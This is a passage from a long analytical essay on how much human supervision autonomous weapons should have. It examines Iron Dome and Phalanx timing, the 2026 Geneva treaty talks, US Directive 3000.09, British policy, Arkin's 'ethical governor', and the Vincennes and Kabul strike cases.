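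Neither system leaves much time for thought, but the gun leaves less. If it can hit a rocket at 1,500 metres and the rocket flies at 300 metres a second, the rocket lands five seconds after coming into range, and the gun needs some of that time to hit it. Iron Dome's missiles reach much farther. Israel's public warnings give a rough idea of the time available. People in Sderot, beside the Gaza Strip, have had about 15 seconds to reach a shelter, and people in Tel Aviv about 90. The crew has to launch well before that time runs out, because the interceptor needs time to reach the rocket.

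Amoroso and Tamburrini place both the Phalanx and Iron Dome at level 4. A Phalanx supervisor can do little about any particular mortar bomb. They help most by knowing where friendly helicopters are and holding fire when one is in the way, which they can prepare for before any rocket appears.

Iron Dome's selection of which rockets to intercept also needs supervision. The system predicts where each rocket will land and normally does not intercept those heading for open ground. This saves interceptors, but it relies on a map of where people live. In 2014, after a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin village in the Negev desert, Israeli rights groups complained that the system treated such villages as open ground because the state did not recognise them. A supervisor with 15 seconds is unlikely to correct such a mistake, so somebody has to correct the map beforehand.

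Debris is the main danger to civilians when either system works as intended. The gun fires around 75 shells a second, so a two-second burst sends about 150 over the city. Shells that missed would come down whole, so the Army uses shells that self-destruct in the air. Their fragments still fall, and if one in a hundred failed to explode, each burst would drop one or two unexploded shells. Iron Dome fires far fewer projectiles and usually intercepts the rocket higher up and farther away, but the wreckage of the interceptor and the rocket still falls on whatever is below. For years Israeli authorities told people to stay in their shelters for ten minutes after a siren, partly because of falling debris.

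The two systems also differ in who is at risk from their debris. Iron Dome protects most of the Israelis its debris could fall on. In Baghdad, the gun protected officials, diplomats and soldiers inside the walls, but some of its shells could come down in neighbourhoods outside them, where residents received less of the benefit.

### Why the same civilians can point both ways

Requiring approval can save civilians by preventing mistaken attacks, and it can kill them by making correct ones too late. It saves lives on balance if:

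mistakes caught × deaths per mistake > attacks made too late × deaths per late attack

Suppose a city's defences and a group of drones hunting army trucks each raise 1,000 alerts. In both cases, the supervisor catches half of the mistakes, and 500 attacks come too late because they had to wait for approval. The other figures are also invented, but they reflect how the two tasks differ.

| | City defence | Drones hunting trucks |
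|---|---|---|
| Mistaken alerts | 2 | 50 |
| Civilians killed per mistake | 4, in an aircraft | 3, in a van |
| Civilians saved by approval | 4 | 75 |
| Civilians killed per late attack | 0.05, by the rocket | 0, because the truck drives away |
| Civilians lost through delay | 25 | 0 |
| Net effect of requiring approval | 21 more deaths | 75 fewer deaths |

Few civilian objects fly towards a city like a rocket, but many civilian vehicles look like army trucks. Delay is also more dangerous with a rocket, which can hit the people below if it is intercepted too late. If an army attacks a truck too late, it mostly just misses an opportunity.

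Requiring approval for the drones could do more harm than good if the escaping trucks carried shells that later killed people in another town. With these figures, that would happen if each truck caused more than 0.15 civilian deaths on average. Debris slightly weakens the case for letting the city's defences fire without approval. If falling fragments from the 500 extra interceptions killed five people, requiring approval would still lead to 16 more deaths overall.

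This explains why level 4 can suit the city and level 3 the road. If the supervisor hesitates, the system should normally intercept a rocket fired at the city, but it should let the truck drive on when the road is full of ordinary traffic.

Even a defensive system may need closer supervision near civilians. Trophy, an Israeli system mounted on armoured vehicles, shoots down anti-tank missiles just before they hit, and the fragments may hit people standing nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it to operate at level 4, except where there are many civilians. But an anti-tank missile fired from 200 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in one second, too soon for anyone to approve an interception. Under this rule, the army would have to switch Trophy off in a crowded street and expose the crew, or keep the tank out.

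The exception also needs a narrow definition of the target. Patriot batteries defend people too, but they can shoot down aircraft with crews inside. If a battery intercepts a rocket and then automatically fires back at the launcher, the strict default would apply to the return fire, because its target is on the ground and may be in a schoolyard.

### An existing rule that depends on place

States have already adopted one rule of the kind the graded view requires, and Amoroso and Tamburrini cite it as a precedent. Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1980, restricts incendiary weapons, which set fire to objects or burn people. It forbids the use of air-delivered incendiary weapons against any military objective within a concentration of civilians. The ban applies "in all circumstances", so a target's military value cannot justify an exception. A concentration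 can be permanent, like a town, or temporary, like a column of refugees.

Such a rule is easy to apply because nobody has to weigh anything. An outside observer who knows what fell, and where, can often tell whether a state broke it. But the Protocol is more lenient about incendiary weapons fired from the ground, even though they burn people in the same way. Attackers may use them if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and they take feasible precautions. The Protocol's definition also leaves out munitions whose incendiary effect is incidental, such as smoke shells, so the rule may not cover white phosphorus designed to make smoke. If a similar ban applied to autonomous weapons, armies could add a supervisor who approves everything and say that the weapon was no longer autonomous.

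A place-based rule would also be harder to apply to a weapon that searches for its target, because the person who launches it, unlike a bomber's crew, may not know where it will strike. A ban on autonomous attacks among civilians would therefore need limits on area and time, or a supervisor who checks the place just before the attack. It would also need an exception for shooting down rockets, or it might prevent Iron Dome from protecting the towns the rule was meant to spare.

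### The treaty talks

Diplomats in Geneva have been considering graded limits for several years. The governmental expert group's 2023 report called for limits on the targets, duration and scope of autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That year, states told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, contains limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. In September 2025, 42 states called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

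The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. The report's definition covers weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that this is broad enough to include a sensor or data centre merely because it could feed information to such a weapon.

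The report reached consensus only after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. That check is close to the minimum that Amoroso and Tamburrini would require for most attacks. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the report's references to human control and judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also said that the work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

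On 29 October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Earlier that month, the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding document.

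The resolution could not bind the review conference of the convention, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, reports that the seven wanted a treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

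Magnus Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the text changed, though he writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. States adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Anews reported that the expert group will also recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding.

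The ICRC's two tiers are prohibitions and restrictions, so the deletion removed any commitment to graded rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, still expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The opponents objected to different things. Russia resisted any mandate to negotiate. The United States opposed binding rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation was looking for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that opposed regulation.

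The positions of several other military powers are less clear. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. In October, France had joined 50 states in calling human control over the use of force urgent, which is compatible with either position. China abstained in the October vote but was open to a protocol in November. According to Excélsior, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position deliberately ambiguous because it favours binding rules only "when conditions have matured".

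The convention works by consensus, so any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028. States that want binding rules could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could agree on strict limits for towns and looser ones for deserts without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to follow them.

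## The view that commanders should decide how much judgment is appropriate

The United States would leave limits of this kind to its own commanders and officials. Its standard of "appropriate" human judgment requires people to exercise judgment over the use of force but sets no level of supervision. In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two outside researchers for the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy.

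The delegation argues that the laws of war already require human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, so states need no new legal terms. It also argues that fixed standards would put armies that obey them at a disadvantage against enemies that do not, and that people stay accountable for a weapon from its design to its use. The first two arguments are consistent only if the proposed rules go further than existing law, because rules that repeated the law would add no disadvantage.

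All three assume that people can exercise judgment long before an attack. The Phalanx gun on a warship is an example. Engineers decide which speeds and headings mark an object as a missile, and testers measure how often the gun misidentifies objects. Lawyers check that the gun is legal. Senior officers write the rules of engagement, which set out when crews may shoot, and the captain switches the gun to automatic after checking that no friendly aircraft are near. By the time a missile appears, all these people have helped decide whether the gun will fire. Requiring someone to approve the shot would add no further judgment, because that person would have no time to think.

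When a system is used over a town, the people who make the early decisions know less about who is at risk. An engineer cannot know that the square fills up on market days, and an officer writing rules for a whole campaign may not know either. The American standard can allow for this. Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that they had deliberately left the standard vague, because the right amount of judgment changes with the surroundings. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of a defence against drones, which may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a complicated urban setting.

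This sounds like the graded view, but the two differ over who decides. Under a treaty with graded limits, states would agree in advance on the minimum supervision for towns. Under the American standard, the government that wants to use a weapon also decides how much supervision the weapon needs.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public edition is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it contains no definition of "appropriate". Several other requirements are more specific:

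- A weapon must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- It must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off.
- Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

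The requirement about time and area resembles the limits the Red Cross wants, but here commanders set the limits themselves. A commander who intends a three-hour search over 25 square kilometres of town meets the requirement if the drone stays inside the boundary and comes down on time.

Some weapons also need a senior review, in which the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense must approve them before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The table applies the directive to some examples. "Materiel" means military equipment, as opposed to people.

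| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that hunts trucks and waits for approval before each attack | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a second mode, in which a supervisor can only veto | Yes, even if crews rarely use that mode |
| Drone that hunts trucks with no supervisor | Yes |
| Supervised gun that shoots down a sudden rocket attack on a staffed base | No, because it defends the base against materiel |
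| The same gun selecting and shooting people near the fence | Yes, because people are not materiel |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No, because it defends a deployed vehicle against materiel |
| Device that jams enemy drones by itself | No, because it uses non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel |

None of the exemptions depends on where a weapon is used. The drone in the first row is exempt from the senior review whether it searches for targets over a desert or a market, although the Pentagon's ordinary legal review and testing still apply.

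Officials must review an approved weapon again if its software, missions, targets or intended surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A drone approved for the open sea might therefore need another review before it searches for targets in a port. But the Defense Department itself judges whether the change is large enough, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Congress later addressed how such waivers are reported in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

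### No human in the loop, and no mention of cities

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in its provisions. The department sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which would make no sense if it had banned them. A drone with no supervisor can pass review if the reviewers conclude that people exercised enough judgment before launch.

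The directive comes closest to requiring supervision by incorporating the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles requires engineers to make it possible to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But the directive does not require anyone to watch the systems, and shutting one off protects bystanders only if someone notices the problem in time.

Officials have contributed to the misunderstanding. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a report that NDTV carried. That describes current practice, which the department could change without breaking its directive. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the department has never stated this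 outright. Just Security also knows of no report that American forces have used such a weapon.

The directive's provisions do not mention civilians or cities either. Before development, reviewers must check that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The department also counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement, which designers must make less likely. It explains that this means reducing such engagements to an acceptable level while still completing missions, and does not require eliminating the risk by never attacking.

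The laws of war protect civilians, and everyone involved must follow them. But those laws don't specify a level of supervision, so a commander won't find in either document how closely someone should watch a drone over a town.

The directive also does not cover software that only proposes targets, because such software is not a weapon. If a program finds a house and an officer approves a strike on it, the bomb may be an ordinary guided one that needs no senior review. CSIS would close this gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the program under the directive, but it could also bring in much ordinary military software. Aurel Sari has a similar concern about the Geneva definition, which he fears might cover a data centre.

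### The British formula

Britain uses similar language. In 2023 a defence minister, James Cartlidge, told Parliament that any weapon able to find, choose and attack targets needed "context-appropriate human involvement", as Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reported. He added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, a promise absent from the American directive.

British and American wording also differs. Cartlidge tied human involvement to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, while the Americans ask for judgment over the use of force in general. American diplomats reject the phrase "meaningful human control", but the British defence ministry describes context-appropriate involvement as the way to achieve it, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

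These differences may matter little in practice. "Context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and a government can change its intentions. In February 2026 the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems because it considered them outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. At the end of May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, since its adversaries would not accept the same limits. He also said that this did not conflict with government policy, according to the Greek news site in.gr.

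Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes the same debate differently, reporting that officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. If Carns was right about the policy, no such requirement existed. Human involvement could then be "context-appropriate" even when no human chose the target, and the British wording would allow as much as the American wording.

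The current government has kept its predecessor's formula. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that after the November conference in Geneva, the minister Luke Pollard again promised context-appropriate human involvement and said that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. Britain's growing ties to the United States could make a stricter policy difficult to apply. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* reports that in September the two countries announced a partnership on AI and autonomy, partly to help their forces work together. If Britain bought an American drone with no radio link to a supervisor, the supervisor could not stop it, even if British policy required that ability.

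### A standard under revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce or publish the change, but Bloomberg obtained the text. A new chapter contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter thus describes a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and perhaps to no human at all.

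The doctrine does not authorise any weapon, and an AI system that "initiates actions" might only redirect a camera. The chapter also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Still, the chapter shows that the current standard is flexible enough for the Pentagon to move its supervisors from approving attacks to monitoring them without changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

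The same edition contains new material on reducing civilian harm. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg could not determine whether the doctrine reflected lessons from the Iran war.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, also calls for a review every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer might meet that definition by watching the footage the morning after a drone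 strike and having the software corrected, even though this would be too late for anyone the drone hit by mistake.

The deadline was 3 September, but no update seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best guide to American policy. The department may have revised the text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The department is also preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

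The administration does not want companies to set the limits either. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, an AI company that supplies it. The Pentagon had wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company had refused to drop safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

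Congress could set limits by law, as Senator Mark Kelly has proposed in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill would require weapons to let operators supervise them and stop an attack, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. It would not require a human in the loop. The condition about design is circular. The rule is meant to influence design, but a manufacturer could build a drone without a radio link and then argue that supervision is inappropriate for that design.

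Kelly's provisions on testing and records are stronger. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision before the forces could use it. An independent team would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and the weapon would need new tests after any significant change to its software or surroundings. The bill contains no waiver for urgent military need. It would also make the Pentagon:

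- keep records of target selection and of what operators did, so that investigators could review an attack afterwards;
- collect reports of failures and near misses, on the model of aviation safety;
- report regularly to Congress on the autonomous weapons it is developing or using;
- set up an office to prevent, reduce and respond to civilian harm.

A Senate panel has separately approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill. Unless Congress passes one of these texts, the department can rewrite the standard by itself.

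### Whether "appropriate" rules anything out

The American directive excludes a drone that nobody has tested, one that strays outside its search area and keeps attacking, and one whose controls confuse trained operators. Critics say the word "appropriate" is too vague, and TecnoAndroid writes that in the British version it could mean practically anything. That criticism goes too far when applied to the American directive as a whole, given what it excludes.

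However, these are all failures of reliability or design, and the critics are right that the directive doesn't rule out any level of supervision. Suppose a drone with no supervisor can reliably hunt army trucks over a town for three hours. Under the directive, reviewers could justify rejecting it because of the danger to people near the trucks, or approving it because a commander chose the area and the time.

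Courts decide case by case what flexible words such as "reasonable" require, and drivers and surgeons can learn from the published judgments what to expect. The Pentagon's reviewers publish no such decisions. Before the 2023 edition, Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper on loops and by then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The prospect of a review may have discouraged the armed services from proposing such weapons, or they may have had none ready.

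Since then outsiders have known even less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new edition made approval easier by clarifying the procedure. Outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon for leaving too little to human judgment. Such a rejection would be the best evidence that the standard has some force. Kelly's reports to Congress would help outsiders find out, even though his definition of human responsibility is loose.

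Defenders of the American position answer that a fixed rule would forbid weapons that spare civilians. The June memorandum claims that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", though it offers no evidence. For example, an army might find a rocket launcher in a car park between blocks of flats, in an area where jamming has cut every radio link. A drone could recognise the launcher and hit it with a small warhead, but nobody could approve the final attack. The alternative would be to fire 20 unguided shells, some of which would probably hit the flats. A rule requiring approval just before every attack would forbid using the drone, while the shells would be subject only to the general laws of war.

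This objection is serious against a uniform rule but much weaker against a graded one. An officer who has seen the launcher and confines the drone to that car park for five minutes has arguably chosen the target, so even Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default might allow the attack. The launcher is also a military objective by nature, as the Red Cross would require. Any duty to choose the drone over the shells comes from the law on precautions, not from the word "appropriate".

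The Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to American flexibility, but its recommendations are close to the graded view. It calls for minimum procedures for review, weapons that can better explain their proposals, and tiers of control for the riskiest functions. It warns that without these measures, human judgment could become a formality once operators face more targets than they can consider.

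People are also under pressure to make the judgments that come before launch more quickly. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

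There are good reasons for haste, since soldiers can die while paperwork delays a defence against drones. The memo leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged, and 10 days may be plenty to review a jammer much like the last one. But if no supervisor will check an attack, the checking has to happen in the reviews before launch. A lawyer with 10 days to assess a gun that fires by itself near a town has to consider where its stray rounds will land, because there may be no time to do so later.

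## The view that supervision should fall where machines do better

Reviews, search limits and last-second approvals all rely on human judgment to protect civilians. Some roboticists and lawyers doubt that it always does. They would judge a way of fighting by how much harm it causes, and they would remove a supervisor who made the results worse. Their argument has five steps:

1. Civilians are owed whichever lawful method of attack harms the fewest of them.
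2. People in combat misread what they see, get tired, panic and take revenge.
3. A machine feels no anger or fear, and it can hold its fire when a target is unclear because it has no life of its own to protect.
4. For some tasks, therefore, machines will eventually harm fewer civilians than people do.
5. An army that still insists on human control of those tasks is accepting extra civilian deaths.

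Most of the moral disagreement is about the first step. Two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman, defend it in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* by arguing that the purpose of the laws of war is to protect civilians, and that soldiers' compassion and restraint matter as ways of doing so. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they wrote that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains". Shany and Shereshevsky reject this reasoning because they value a soldier's freedom to spare even a lawful target.

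The remaining steps depend on facts, and the more careful defenders say so. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers can, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. Heller says he would join the campaign against killer robots if machines never reached that standard.

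### Soldiers under stress

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, supports the second step with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

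These figures are a good reason to doubt that a human presence makes war humane. They are weaker evidence about supervisors, because the survey covered troops on the ground, many of whom had lost friends. A supervisor watching drone video from another continent cannot physically assault anyone there. Anger might still affect which attacks the supervisor approves, but the survey did not measure this.

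Some of Arkin's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. He cites the American military historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of one group of Second World War soldiers fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures. But if he was right, many soldiers hold back from killing, and an army that replaced them with machines would lose that restraint along with their anger.

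Arkin's best argument is that a robot could wait longer than a soldier before deciding whether to fire. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, the soldier on duty may have a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a father whose brakes have failed. If the soldier waits and the driver is a bomber, the soldier may die. A robot could let the car come closer, and if it guessed wrong, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier.

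But a remotely controlled robot can wait just as long. The father is safer because the soldier is no longer standing in the road, and moving the soldier does not require taking the decision away from a person. The advantage also shrinks if the robot is guarding a platoon, since waiting then endangers the soldiers behind it.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software that they call an "ethical governor". They took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it blocks the attack unless all of these conditions hold:

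- The software is sufficiently certain that it has identified a lawful target.
- No prohibition applies. Programmers write the prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, in a form that software can test, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
- At least one standing order requires the attack. Without such an order, the drone holds its fire.
- The expected harm to civilians and buildings is within a limit that depends on the target's military importance.

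To meet the last condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no combination passes, the drone doesn't attack. When a rule blocks an attack, the operator receives a message identifying the rule.

The team tested a prototype governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Because the rule applied to landmarks, it would not have protected a funeral procession in an ordinary street. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. The team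 had invented the damage figures and limits for the demonstration.

The prototype showed that software can apply rules to a description of a scene, but not that it can produce a correct description, because the designers assumed that accurate identification of targets would become possible. Arkin calls the work "very preliminary" and lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems. He later told Robohub that his team had adapted the governor for health care, where misjudging people's condition could matter just as much.

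Anderson and Waxman suggest a rule for early autonomous weapons that is easier to program than a calculation of proportionality. The rule would forbid an attack, or require an operator's approval, whenever the software detected a person within a set distance of the target. Requiring approval, however, would restore human supervision wherever civilians are close.

A governor can only block attacks, so it works much like a supervisor with a veto, and an army could use both. The design therefore supports adding a software check to the human one, but removing the supervisor would need a separate argument.

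### Iran Air Flight 655

That separate argument usually begins with fatal human mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings, and about seven minutes after take-off the captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

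The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It described "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make new information fit a story they already believe. The investigators did not find the captain negligent, given what his crew had told him and how little time he had. They recommended showing altitude more clearly on the ship's large displays.

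Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, concludes from the case that a man in the loop "is not a panacea". He was then head of international law at the US Naval War College and was answering Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. Arkin uses the same case to argue that robots need not be vulnerable to scenario fulfillment.

The Vincennes case shows that a person can receive correct data from a machine and still act as if the opposite were true, but it does not show that an autonomous ship would have spared the airliner. A program that attacked only descending aircraft would not have fired, but one that attacked any unidentified aircraft that approached from that airport and did not answer the radio would have killed the same people. The computers measured the airliner's height correctly, which is much easier than establishing who was on board.

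The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and correctly decided that it was not a threat. A second opinion from his ship might have saved the airliner, so the case can equally support the argument for better supervision.

Schmitt's other example is even less clear. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past for a close look but mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Schmitt argues that human judgment can be less reliable than technical indicators in combat. But the fighters' electronic identification system had also failed to recognise the helicopters as friendly, partly because they were transmitting the wrong code. Software relying on that system might have made the same mistake.

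### The Kabul drone strike

The Americans who killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had about eight hours to decide, compared with minutes for the crew of the Vincennes. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The Americans had intelligence about a possible further attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed such a car around the city and saw the driver and other men loading what they took to be explosives. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children, in the courtyard of his home.

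The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication failures, but no violation of the law. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but Said said the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended measures against confirmation bias and better checks for civilians before strikes.

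The Ahmadi case shows that extra time and physical safety do not guarantee good judgment. The people watching him faced no danger from his car, although they feared for the troops at the airport. Several of them watched the same video for hours and only became more convinced of their mistake. Anyone who wants a human to approve each attack has to explain why that person would be more sceptical than they were.

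The strike is little evidence of how an autonomous weapon would have performed, because people selected the target and decided to fire. Software instructed to find a white Corolla whose driver loaded containers might have picked out the same car. Arkin's governor would have helped only if it had detected the family or recognised that the car's identity was uncertain. Software that searched the video for children might well have stopped the strike, but it could have done so by alerting the crew.

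Both disasters involved people who could start an attack, so they are weak evidence about a supervisor who can only stop one. A person who is bad at choosing targets may still notice when a machine has chosen badly, though defenders of autonomy sometimes treat these as the same job.

### Harm to the people who supervise

Keeping people involved in killing can also harm them. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which 98% of surviving troops suffered psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, a third of Israeli casualties were psychiatric. He also reports that 115 American soldiers killed themselves in 2007, up from 102 the year before. If machines could do the killing, fewer people would have to live with having done it.

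Arkin's figures concern soldiers in general, many of whom were afraid for their own lives. A supervisor at a distant base does not face that danger, but may watch a family for days and then see its members die. In 2014 the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3% of the more than 1,000 US Air Force drone operators they surveyed had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They cited higher rates, of 10 to 18%, for troops returning from deployment.

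Arkin also worries about "numbed killing", in which distance lets people kill without regret. Numbed operators may approve attacks carelessly, while operators who feel too much may suffer for years. Shorter shifts and psychological care could help those who suffer without removing supervision. Distress may also make some supervisors more careful, so sparing them could increase the danger to civilians. Most people would accept some distress among trained adults if it prevented deaths, so the argument for sparing supervisors is strongest where they add nothing to civilian safety.

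### A person and a machine together

The main reply to the whole position is that it is wrong to compare people with machines. The legal scholar Marta Bo, whom Heller quotes, says that armies mostly combine people with AI, so the important question is how well different combinations work.

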